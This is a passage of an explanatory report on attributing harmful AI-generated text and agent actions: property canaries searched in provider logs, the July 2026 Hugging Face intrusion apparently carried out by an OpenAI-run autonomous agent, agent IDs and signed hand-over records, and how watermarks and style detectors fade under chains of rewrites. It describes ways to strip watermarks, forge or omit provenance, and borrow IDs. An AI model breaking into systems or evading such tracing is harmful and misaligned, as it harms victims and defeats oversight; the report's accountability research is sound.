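The simplest canary is a random string, such as an invented order number in a support message. A long enough string will almost never match by accident, even in a billion log entries. In Chocron and colleagues' tests, the search recovered every string they planted in a conversation. But ordinary processing can remove a string before it reaches the model. Speech recognition may transcribe it wrongly, and an agent that summarises its earlier messages may leave it out. When a language model first extracted the content of web pages, the best-placed strings still survived more than 60% of the time.

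The sturdier canaries use properties instead of strings, in five steps:

1. The investigator lists properties that would be normal in the setting, such as a caller's mood, topic or habits of speech. The list for conversations had 30.
2. The investigator picks k of them at random, keeps the choice secret, and works them into something the agent will read.
3. The investigator sends the provider the k properties, a narrow time window and a number m.
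4. A classifier at the provider checks every session in the window for those properties.
5. The provider ranks the sessions that have at least m of the k. It can then investigate the accounts itself or pass the results to the investigator.

A single property, such as the caller being angry, does little to identify a session because many callers are angry, so the method depends on an unusual combination of properties. Chocron and colleagues checked how often each property appeared in 500 ordinary texts. They dropped the very rare ones, which would stand out to a suspicious operator, and the very common ones, which would match too many innocent sessions.

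They tested the method on synthetic conversations, real web pages and an agent that solved web-security exercises. The table shows the results with five planted properties, before and after another model rephrased everything the agent read.

| Setting | Properties required | Found, no rephrasing | Found, rephrased | Innocent sessions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 1.5% |
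| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 10.6% |
| Security exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 3.6% |

Generic rephrasing weakened detection most in conversations, and detection is weaker still when the operator knows which properties an investigator might use. The figures may also somewhat overstate detection, because the marked web pages and security exercises were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more material to analyze. The false-positive rate for the security exercises is based on only 150 sessions.

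The false-positive rates are a bigger problem. A rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 innocent matches in a window of 100,000 conversations, and a rate of 10.6% would produce 10,600 in a window of 100,000 web sessions. Partial matches are common because ordinary conversations contain enough of the properties, even though there are 142,506 ways to choose five from a list of 30. A stricter rule for conversations, which required six of nine properties, found 79.0% of the marked ones and wrongly matched 0.20% of innocent ones, which would still be 200 in a window of 100,000.

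Chocron and colleagues describe the result as a list for the provider to review. They also recommend that only authorised investigators make requests, that providers keep a record of each request, and that someone review a match before anyone acts on it.

Repeating the test could greatly shorten the list. Suppose an investigator contacts the same agent three times, with a fresh set of properties each time, and the provider looks for an account that matches all three times. At the rates for conversations, and if the errors are independent, about 0.3 of 100,000 innocent accounts would match all three times on average. The right account would have a 90% chance of matching all three times, or 57% if an intermediary rephrased the messages. The errors may well not be independent, since a customer with thousands of simultaneous conversations has many more chances to match.

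The agent also has to be still active, and the investigator has to be able to reach it. Reaching it is straightforward if it answers phone calls or chat messages. If it chooses its own contacts, the investigator has to guess where it will go next and leave the canary there. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary, but the mistake doesn't implicate anyone else.

In the fraud example, an investigator could put a canary in a reply to D's post and hope that D reads it. A match in a provider's logs would identify the account behind whichever hosted model processed the reply. That could be D's own model or another in the pipeline, but it might not be A, which wrote the script earlier and may never see the reply. Canaries are therefore better for finding who is running an agent now than for finding which model first wrote a harmful text.

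### How investigators traced the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how investigators can trace an agent when each side has only part of the evidence. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. The company had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but didn't know which model was behind them, or even whether it was hosted or open-weight, so it had no obvious provider to ask.

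OpenAI describes what happened next in its technical report on the incident:

- On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data.
- On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Nothing at that point connected the alert with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account on another company's storage service. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion.
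- Hugging Face also reported that the same storage account, and the hostname of an internal OpenAI system, had appeared in its own investigation.

OpenAI concluded that its models were probably responsible and told Hugging Face the same day. It announced this publicly on 21 July. At the end of the month, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the public still didn't know when OpenAI had realised its models were involved. The technical report later gave the date as 20 July.

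Exact string matches on credentials, an account and a hostname connected the two investigations, so nobody needed to recognise a model's style or detect a watermark. Having several independent matches also made coincidence very unlikely, which a single similarity score could not have done.

The identification still depended on OpenAI noticing a problem in its own systems and getting in touch. Chocron and colleagues point out that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. OpenAI was both the provider and the operator, so nobody had to search customers' accounts. If the agents had belonged to a customer who wanted to stay hidden, the same strings might have been in that customer's session logs, but Hugging Face would have had to persuade the right provider to look for them.

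## Agent IDs and signed records of each hand-over

Hugging Face had records of thousands of actions by its attacker but could not tell whose agent was responsible. Agent IDs would solve this by linking each agent to a record of what it is and who answers for it. Under other proposals, agents would also sign what they pass on, so an investigator could trace a text back through a pipeline without comparing the wording at any stage.

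Tang and Saadé (2026) argue in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* that ordinary accounts are a poor basis for tracing an agent's actions, because an agent may log in once and then take thousands of actions across several services, sometimes for more than one person. They want records from which investigators can tell who authorised an agent, where it ran, how its configuration changed and where in a chain of agents something went wrong.

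### What an ID contains and where it leads

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent. A model's name isn't specific enough, because two instances of the same model can have different users and behave differently. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

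The ID would consist of an identifier, with one part for the system and one for the instance, and further information about that instance. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with:

- the system's published documentation
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the IDs of the instances that created this one, and of any it has created.

The user's name isn't on this list. The company that runs the system for its users would issue the ID, and could keep a record of which customer account the ID belongs to. For people who run agents on their own machines, Chan and colleagues suggest that an automated service could issue the IDs, much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites.

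They illustrate the use of IDs with a fictional case in which someone tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make them:

1. Each sub-agent gives its ID to the telephone service, which stores it with the record of the call.
2. Victims complain to the telephone service, which informs the police.
3. The police learn from the IDs which companies run the sub-agents, and ask those companies for their logs, with a warrant if necessary.
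4. The links between IDs lead from the sub-agents to the agent that created them, and from there to the user.

Chan and colleagues say IDs might only save time in this case, because the police could also trace the calls through internet addresses.

The links between IDs also may not follow the path of the text. Suppose the fraudster in the four-model example uses a coordinating agent to create A, B, C and D and give each its task. All four IDs would link to the coordinator. That would help the police find the fraudster, but it wouldn't show which of the four wrote the script.

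### Identity, permission and provenance

An investigator may need three kinds of record, and an ID is only one of them.

| Record | What it establishes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Which agent acted and who answers for it | D published the post, and a particular company runs D |
| Delegation credential | Who allowed the agent to act, and within what limits | A customer authorised D to post from this account |
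| Provenance record | What the agent received, from whom, and what it produced | C received B's Spanish translation and produced the summary |

The most familiar delegation credentials use OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. The signed tokens that South and colleagues propose for agents also use OAuth. *PCM* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which a named person approves exact terms, such as a $120 refund on order 81. An agent that passes this authority to another agent can narrow it but not widen it.

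Even a valid credential may provide no evidence about a text. It records who had permission when somebody issued it, and need not have any connection to what the agent wrote later, as Liu and Yu (2026) point out in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Only a provenance record can link D's Spanish post to A's English draft, because neither an ID nor a credential has to refer to either text.

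### Walking back from D's post

Provenance records rely on digital signatures. Each company has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It signs a record with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Changing a single character of the record makes the signature invalid.

In Liu and Yu's design, the model never has access to the key. Software at the company hosting the agent hashes each output and signs a record containing the hash. Each record also refers to the previous agent's record, which contains the hash of that agent's output.

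The table shows a slightly simplified version for the fraud example, with the hash of each input listed separately. Real hashes are usually 64 characters long, but these have only four.

| Signed record | Received from | Hash of input | Hash of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A customer account | 19c4 (prompt) | 7f3a (English draft) |
| B | A | 7f3a (English draft) | b02e (Spanish translation) |
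| C | B | b02e (Spanish translation) | 5d91 (summary) |
| D | C | 5d91 (summary) | 5d91 (post) |

The investigator starts with the post and works backwards:

1. The hash of the post is 5d91, which matches the output in D's record. D's input has the same hash, so D changed nothing. The record names C as the sender.
2. C's record shows that C produced 5d91 after receiving b02e from B.
3. B's record shows that B produced b02e after receiving 7f3a from A.
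4. A's record shows that A produced 7f3a in response to a prompt from a customer account. No other agent comes before it, so A is the origin model.

The investigator has now traced the Spanish post back to the English draft without reading either. The result would be the same even if B and C had rewritten the text beyond recognition. It also doesn't depend on the length of the post, which was too short for most of the watermark and style tests.

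The records don't contain the draft's text, so the investigator has to ask A's company for it and can confirm that it is the right text by checking its hash against the record. Comparing the texts may show whether the harmful part was already in A's draft or came from an intermediary. C's record proves only that C received the translation, not how much of it C used.

The method depends on exact copies at every hand-over. If the social network removes a double space from D's post, the hash no longer matches D's record. D would have to attach its record to the post, or the network would have to keep the text exactly as D submitted it.

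### Missing links

Suppose C doesn't sign anything. D's record still names C as the sender, so the investigator can ask the company behind C for its logs. If the logs are gone, nothing connects 5d91 with b02e. A and B have signed valid records, but the investigator can find them only by searching for texts with a similar meaning, which is error-prone.

Liu and Yu's records at least make some gaps visible. Each record includes the number of hand-overs before it, so the checking software rejects a chain with a record missing. But D could also start a new chain and falsely record that nobody sent it the text, and then the investigator would see no gap.

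Copying by hand also breaks the chain. If a person copies B's translation from one window and pastes it into C, C's record lists that person's account as the sender instead of B. If the copy is exact, its hash is still b02e, and B's company could find the match by searching its records for that hash. Changing even one comma would change the hash, so the search would no longer find a match.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that users could avoid links between IDs by copying text into a new session. A company could look for similar inputs across the same user's sessions, but they consider this invasive and perhaps suitable only for high-stakes uses. This check also wouldn't help in the fraud example, where each company sees only its own sessions. Software that the user runs can also leave IDs unlinked without manual copying, because a company whose model supplies part of the text may not know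 that the software is combining it with text from elsewhere.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key signed the record, but the record can still be wrong. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) introduced errors into 129 hand-over records before signing them, and all 129 signatures were valid. An agent with its own key can also sign a lie. PCM addresses this by giving the key to a separate service that the agent can't control and that keeps its own log of the agent's tool calls.

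This protects against a dishonest agent but not necessarily against a dishonest company. Liu and Yu assume that the company's signing software signs only accurate records. If C's operator controls that software, the operator could sign a record that falsely names another company's agent as the source of the text. The checking software would accept this record in a chain where only the recipient signs each hand-over. Anyone who stole C's key could do the same.

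Liu and Yu's solution is to require both companies to sign. C's record would then be valid only if the company running the supposed sender had also signed that hand-over, so a forger would need both companies' keys. The disadvantage is that the hand-over fails if the sender's company is offline, doesn't answer or refuses to sign.

A second signature prevents C from blaming an innocent company, but it doesn't prevent C from leaving out the real sender. C's operator could claim that C wrote the summary from scratch, which would require no other company's signature, and the trail would end at C. An established company would have little reason to take the blame for someone else's fraud script, but a fraudster who registered C under a false name would have nothing to lose.

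The time and data that signing adds seem unlikely to be an obstacle. Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks in which one agent passed work to another, which called a tool and used a small language model to write a text. With both companies' signatures, a task took 813 milliseconds on average, compared with 771 without records. The extra evidence came to about 2 kilobytes. In a separate test on three cloud servers, creating the records took 3.7 milliseconds and checking them took 5.0, not counting encryption of the connection or the model's running time.

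Liu and Yu's software also rejected all 27,000 chains they had deliberately corrupted, for example by removing a record from the middle. They treat this as evidence that the software follows its rules, not as proof that it can't be defeated. They ran all the services themselves, so the tests don't show whether independent companies would cooperate.

### Proposals and their status

Many of the current proposals are Internet-Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Individuals can submit drafts without the IETF's endorsement, and a draft expires after six months unless someone updates it.

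*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), part of a proposed protocol for communication between agents, describes the scheme closest to the walk-back above. Every request would carry an Agent-ID and an Owner-ID, which identifies the person or organisation accountable for the agent. Services would refuse a request that had an Agent-ID but no Owner-ID. Each agent's records would form a chained log, and a record that continued another agent's work would have to include that agent's ID and the hash of its relevant record. By default, investigators would fetch records from the agent's own store. A fraudster could take that store offline, although other companies might have kept copies of the records they received.

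*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes that competing registrars sell IDs under common rules, much as companies sell internet domain names today. Where possible, each ID would depend on a key built into a physical security chip, so creating a thousand fake identities would require a thousand devices. Agents without such a chip could still register, but with a lower level of trust. Unlike Hood, Drake doesn't require an agent to have a human operator, so an ID might lead an investigator to a chip but not to a person.

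*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and outside services each record their own part of an interaction, with a shared identifier to connect the records. In the paper's example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The mistake could lie with the user's own agent, the booking agency's or the airline's. The paper notes that an outsider can't settle such a dispute from an agent's own records, and suggests storing records separately from the agent or registering them in an independent log.

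They and a colleague at Microsoft also asked the IETF to consider forming a working group on the subject, in a request titled *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026.

Two other drafts cover parts of the problem. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' chained logs, with optional signatures. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents. Its authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta.

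| Draft | Main purpose | Latest listed version | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood | IDs and provenance records | June 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Drake | Issuing IDs | April 2026 | 31 October 2026 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Connecting different parties' records | September 2026 | 11 March 2027 |
| Sharif | Log format | August 2026 | 19 February 2027 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Identity and delegation | July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |

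None of these documents is a standard. *AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found that no technical standard covered a delegation from start to finish and that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents.

Delegation is the part closest to everyday use, because companies already use OAuth widely, but an OAuth token usually works with only one service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a token can't connect an agent's activities at different services or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. For registries, Drake lists a working implementation by 1id.com (Drake's own organisation) and two services that accept its IDs. This is some evidence that the software works, but not that the wider system of competing registrars would.

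### Operators who won't register

Chan and colleagues argue that services can give even fraudsters a reason to register their agents by requiring an ID before an agent can do something valuable. A telephone company could refuse to connect an agent without an ID, and a website could limit how many requests such an agent makes. The website would first have to recognise that it is dealing with an agent, though, and the 2025 paper describes CAPTCHAs, the usual tests for telling people from machines, as unreliable.

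In the fraud example, the social network could require an ID from D, because D needs its permission to post. It can't require one from A, B and C, which never contact it. An investigator might therefore learn who runs D and still have no way to reach A. Canaries don't require D to register, but they work best for finding agents that are still active.

Registration may also create false confidence. The 2025 paper cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others, apparently because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a certificate. An agent registry with weak checks could attract fraudsters for the same reason.

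### Stolen and borrowed IDs

Anyone who steals an agent's key can act under its name, and the evidence will point to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warn that people accused in this way may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system failed. They recommend against treating an ID as conclusive evidence on its own.

Hood proposes revoking a stolen identity and treating anything signed after the revocation as suspect. But earlier records remain valid, including any that the thief signed before the owner noticed. Drake's chips make keys harder to copy. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that checks the operator's identity with biometrics, such as a fingerprint or face scan, and uses cryptographic proofs to confirm that the agent is running the registered code.

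These measures make theft harder, but they can't stop someone from lending out their ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that owners may hesitate to lend an ID because a borrower could permanently damage its reputation. But they think it would be hard to track or stop owners who use the ID themselves and then hand over what they obtain, as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor. In a scam like the one OpenAI described, where the workers at the keyboards may have been trafficking victims, a biometric scan could identify a worker instead of the organiser.

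### Surveillance

IDs that help police trace a fraudster could also help governments and companies track other people. Services could follow an agent's ID across the internet as they follow people with cookies, and tracking a personal assistant that runs for months would reveal a lot about its owner. Chan and colleagues also worry about leaked databases and about governments forcing companies to identify users. The 2025 paper adds that losing anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Provenance records would expose even more, because records containing only hashes would still show who worked with whom and when.

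One reply is to require IDs only for actions with serious consequences. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring them for large financial transactions and for contacting people. They would still let agents without IDs use services under tighter limits. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies and regulators, give opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and making biological materials as examples.

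Another reply is to keep the owner's identity secret until there is a legal reason to disclose it. In the workshop's proposal, a registry would check who is responsible for an agent and issue it a pseudonymous identifier, like a car's number plate. A business could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask the registry for more information before a risky transaction. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive data and disclose it under due process if the agent caused harm.

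The proposal uses "pairwise" identifiers, which in existing login systems are different for each service, so two services can't combine their records by comparing them. This protects privacy, but a bank and a telephone company couldn't tell on their own that the same agent had defrauded customers of both. Only the registry could make the connection, which would make it more useful to investigators and a more attractive target. The requirement for due process offers little protection in a country where the government controls the courts.

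Limiting IDs to consequential actions also makes it harder to trace a text to its source. Posting publicly might count as consequential, so D would need an ID. Drafting, translating and shortening text are ordinary office tasks, and a rule designed to protect privacy would probably exempt A, B and C. To trace a post back beyond D, the social network would have to require signed records of where the post came from as well as D's ID. That would extend record-keeping to much harmless writing and translation, which is the kind of monitoring the limit was supposed to prevent.

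## Whether any trace in the text can survive a capable rewriter

If A, B and C carry no IDs and keep no records, the investigator has only the wording of D's post. Researchers disagree about how much an investigator can still learn from that wording once a good model has rewritten it. Pessimists rely on two theorems, one about detectors in general and the other about watermarks. Optimists accept the theorems but doubt that real rewriters often meet the conditions under which no useful trace would remain.

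### A limit on every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* proves a limit on how well any detector can tell two sources apart. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between them. Take every possible yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it contains the word "kindly", and compare how often the answer is yes for each source. TV is the largest difference, which *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* writes as

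TV(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)|,

where P and Q are the two sources and the maximum is over all sets of texts E. TV is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if they have no texts in common. The limit is

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUC, also called AUROC, is the ranking measure introduced earlier. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. If TV is 0.2, the AUC can't exceed 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

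The total variation distance (TV) between the texts a detector should flag and those it shouldn't is the largest difference in how often any yes-or-no test can come out "yes" on the two groups. A detector is such a test, so its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of innocent texts can catch at most 21% of the texts it should flag. Catching 90% at that false-positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

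A rewriter that works from the text alone can't add information about the text's origin or increase the total variation distance (TV) between two sources. Anyone with the originals could put them through the same rewriter before testing, so the best test on the originals is at least as good as the best test on the rewritten texts. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) proves the same principle for another measure of the difference between two sources.

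In the earlier example, each rewriter replaced a telltale habit of phrasing with the other model's habit one time in ten. TV is then 1 for the draft, 0.8 for the translation and 0.64 for the summary. After seven such rewrites it would be 0.21, and no detector could have an AUC above 0.69.

The formula doesn't show how large TV is in practice. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* argues that the distance between human and machine text shrinks as models get better at imitating people, and supports this with estimates for artificial data and for GPT-2 models of different sizes. If two models wrote almost exactly like people, they would also write like each other, and style classifiers couldn't tell them apart even without a rewriter. Current models are far from that point, since classifiers can often identify the source of text that hasn't been rewritten. A watermark deliberately increases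 TV, and the paper acknowledges that the limit can be close to 1 for watermarked text. The dispute over watermarks is therefore about how much of the added distance a rewriter removes.

### The impossibility theorem for watermarks

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish between strong and weak watermarks. A weak watermark resists only a specified range of changes. A strong one would resist every attacker with realistic computing power, unless the attacker made the text significantly worse. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two conditions:

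- The attacker can judge whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original did.
- The attacker can make random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

By the theorem, such an attacker can efficiently obtain an answer that is at least as good as the original and that the detector probably won't flag. The attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which watermark the text has. A secret key offers no protection because, after enough changes, the text no longer depends on it, so the detector flags the new text about as often as it flags unwatermarked text.

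Zhang and colleagues also tried this on 200-token news passages from Llama 2. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green list and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. GPT-4 rated the originals only slightly better than the rewritten versions.

The theorem covers attackers who preserve a text's quality but not necessarily its meaning. An attacker who starts with a watermarked essay may finish with a different essay that would get the same grade. A translator or summariser must keep the content, so the theorem doesn't rule out a mark in the meaning that survives faithful translation. A fraudster can change the content, since any script that deceives victims equally well will do.

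### Whether the conditions hold

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions on three watermarks, including the green list. They altered texts from Llama-3.1-70B in several ways, making up to 1,000 small edits or up to 100 rewrites of the whole document. Language models then compared each altered text with two possible originals and picked the right one in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts were not independent of the originals.

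Deciding which of two known texts a rewrite came from is much easier than identifying the model that wrote the original, because the subject matter alone may be enough. The result is therefore more encouraging for log searches, where the provider has the possible originals, than for watermarks.

The other condition did not fully hold either. The best automatic judge of quality, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, had an F1 score of only 77.4 out of 100 against human judgments. On average, the attacks removed the watermark 26.1% of the time, or 10.5% after adjusting for cases where human reviewers thought the text had become worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that gradual changes can connect every good text to every other. Turning a *Star Wars* story into a *Lord of the Rings* story step by step, for example, would probably produce muddled versions in between.

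These averages make watermarks look safer than they are, because an attacker would choose the most effective method. After the quality adjustment, the best method against each watermark succeeded about 18%, 23% and 49% of the time. The reviewers also saw at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and method.

The low removal rates also contrast with those of Liang and colleagues, who found that one ChatGPT paraphrase brought detection of every watermark below 30%. Harel-Canada and colleagues rejected changes that their automatic judge marked down, which may have kept more of the original wording. Their judges date from early 2025 or before, and they acknowledge that cheaper reasoning models could make such attacks more practical. Zhang and colleagues expected both conditions to become easier to meet as models improved.

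### What a robustness proof guarantees

Even a weak watermark can come with a proof, usually that the detector will flag any changed text within a stated distance of the original. For Unigram, the distance is the number of edits, such as token insertions, deletions or replacements.

The 200-token draft in the earlier example has 140 green tokens, and the detector needs 129 to exceed z = 4. With a fixed green list like Unigram's, replacing one token removes at most one green token, so the watermark is certain to survive any 11 replacements, or 5.5% of the text. If the list depends on the preceding token, each replacement can affect two positions, so the watermark is certain to survive only five.

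These are worst cases, because a rewriter without the key can't deliberately choose red words, and about half of its replacements will be green by chance. With the fixed list, it would have to replace about 55 tokens before the expected green count fell to 129. The watermark may survive beyond the guaranteed distance, but the proof no longer applies there. The attacks on Unigram in *Watermarks in the Sand* were not limited to that distance, so their results are consistent with Unigram's proof.

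A guarantee of this kind covers light proofreading but can't extend to model B's translation of the script into Spanish, which replaces nearly every token.

### More text and lighter rewriting

The optimists' main mathematical argument is that investigators can often collect more than one text. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use the example of a social-media account with many posts. Even if the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is small for one post, it approaches 1 exponentially fast for the whole collection as the number of posts grows. Detection becomes impossible only if the two sources produce exactly the same distribution of texts.

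Suppose that after rewriting, a certain phrase appears in 60% of posts originally written by model A and 40% of those originally written by model B. If nothing else distinguishes the two sets of posts, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.2. An investigator with 100 independent posts from one of the models could count how many contain the phrase and identify the right model about 98% of the time. If another rewrite narrowed the gap to 55% and 45%, the same accuracy would require about 400 posts. In the theorem from Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of texts needed also grows in proportion to 1/TV².

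The simplest version of their argument assumes that the texts are independent and come from the same source. An active account may provide enough texts, but an investigator with a single harmful document can't use the argument.

Another reply is that many intermediaries change very little. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to improve each of 50 scientific abstracts ten times in a row while preserving its claims and results. With randomness set as low as possible, the first pass changed about 6% of the text and the last changed 0.03%. Every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 passes on average.

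Wu and colleagues did not test watermarks or attribution, but changes this small should leave most of a watermark in place. If polishing broke 10% of the word pairs in the 200-token draft with 140 green tokens, the expected z-score would fall only from 5.7 to 5.1.

This reply works for editing but not for translation or summarisation, which may replace most of the words even when nobody is trying to hide the source. As in Armstrong's tests, the intermediary's task seems to matter more than intent.

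### What happens over several rewrites

*A Ship of Theseus* took texts by people and six language models and had several paraphrasers rewrite each one three times. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, the best classifier's F1 for naming the original source fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after one rewrite, 0.31 after the second and 0.29 after the third. Guessing would score about 0.14. Style changed much more than content, and informal writing such as Reddit comments was affected more than news articles and scientific abstracts.

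The rewritten texts had also moved towards ChatGPT's style. On news articles rewritten once, the classifier's F1 was 0.26 when the researchers counted the original source as the right answer, but 0.65 when they counted ChatGPT. The classifier spread its errors more evenly after rewriting by Dipper, which was not one of the possible answers. In the fraud example, an investigator who relied on style would therefore be more likely to name model C than model A.

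These results come from 2023 models and from classifiers trained only on untouched text. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, used newer models and a longer chain, but asked only whether an idea came from a person or a machine:

1. They collected 846 computer science papers published between 2017 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.
2. Language models extracted the research problem from each paper and proposed their own solution.
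3. Models summarised both the human idea and the machine idea.
4. Models rewrote the summaries over four more stages as general paraphrases, simple explanations, brief summaries or technical accounts, never using the same type twice in a row.

The strongest classifier's F1 fell from 0.92 on the first summaries to 0.63 at the fifth stage, where guessing would score about 0.5. Across all classifiers and both training methods, the average fall was 0.254. Simple explanations for non-experts were the hardest to classify.

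The classifiers trained on texts from the same stage they were tested on, and had four times as many examples at later stages as at the first, so unfamiliar rewriting can't explain this fall. But the task was unusually hard because models had rewritten the human ideas too, which made machine-like wording an unreliable sign of a machine idea. Shahriar and colleagues also don't report a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which an investigator would need.

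*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* reports that the green-list test caught 99.8% of watermarked 300-token texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. One paraphrase by Dipper lowered this to 80.7%, and one by a small Llama 2 model to 54.6%. After five paraphrases, the test caught fewer than 20%.

In *Chainwash*, Ameen, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured the decline in more detail. They tested a form of the green-list watermark on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which can fill in words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Four open-weight models rewrote 1,605 texts of about 300 tokens up to five times. Each chain of rewrites used one model and one type of instruction, such as paraphrasing or simplifying.

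At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected 87.9% of the original marked texts. After one rewrite, it detected between 14% and 41%, depending on the model and the instruction. After five rewrites, it detected a little over 10% on average. In the most damaging case it detected 4.86%, no more than the 5% expected for unmarked texts.

The table compares the three studies that report results at each stage. For the watermark, it gives the share of green tokens above the 25% expected by chance, averaged over all rewriters and instructions.

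| Study | Measure | Before | 1 rewrite | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Ship of Theseus* | F1, which of seven sources | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Shahriar and colleagues | F1, person or machine | – | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Ameen and colleagues | Extra green tokens, percentage points | 12.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

In the watermark study, the first rewrite removed 74% of the signal, but 14% remained after five. In the earlier worked example, every rewriter was assumed to leave 30% of the signal it receives, which would leave only 0.2% after five. That assumption is too pessimistic for a chain that repeats the same model and instruction.

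The remaining signal is too weak for most investigations. By the length formula used earlier, reaching z = 4 would take about 200 tokens before rewriting and about 10,400 after five rewrites. Some of the excess over 25% may not come from the watermark, since 25% is a theoretical rate and the rewriters' own word preferences could raise the actual rate slightly.

### Why the losses slow down

A model seems to change a text less when it is already in the form the model tends to produce. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row. The models tended to alternate between two wordings, so each version resembled the one two steps earlier.

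This pattern persisted when the rewriting switched between four models. The paraphrases also became more predictable to a model that had not written them, which suggests that the text was moving towards wording that several models tend to produce. If so, later rewriters in a mixed chain may change less than expected, but it may also be harder to tell which of them produced the final wording.

Geng and colleagues ran chains of 50 rewrites on single sentences. When models always chose the likeliest next word, most chains soon entered a short loop. Qwen, for example, kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". More random settings produced more variety. When GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash took turns rewriting, some sentences still recurred.

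These loops matter to the pessimists' argument because rewriting can't increase TV but need not reduce it to zero. No detector can separate drafts from two origin models if they end up in the same loop, but if they end up in different loops, the difference can last through any number of further rewrites. Geng and colleagues note that nothing guarantees a single common end point. The rewriter has replaced much of the wording, so the lasting difference would probably be in the content. It would therefore help a watermark tied to meaning more than one tied to individual tokens.

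None of this shows how quickly evidence disappears when the task changes at each step. Shahriar and colleagues built chains in which the task did change, and F1 was still falling noticeably at the third and fourth stages. Ameen and colleagues say they did not test chains of different rewriters.

### A test that could settle the dispute

A suitable benchmark would start with harmless texts from several current models, some of them watermarked. It would pass each text through a chain of different current models, with translation and summary steps in varying orders. Innocent texts would go through the same chains, and the benchmark would measure every method's detection rate at the same false-positive rates after each step. It would also need texts of different lengths, and some from models missing from the list of candidates.

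No such benchmark is known as of December 2026. *Chainwash* tests long chains at a fixed false-positive rate, but it covers only one watermark and includes no translation or mixed chains. Shahriar and colleagues varied the instructions but did not try to identify the origin model. The PAN 2026 competition built mixed chains, but only to test searches for source documents.

The pessimists expect detection rates in mixed chains to fall to the false-positive rate within a few steps, even for long texts. The optimists expect the rates to level off above it, and expect pooling more text from the same source to raise them again.

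## How certain an attribution must be before anyone is accused

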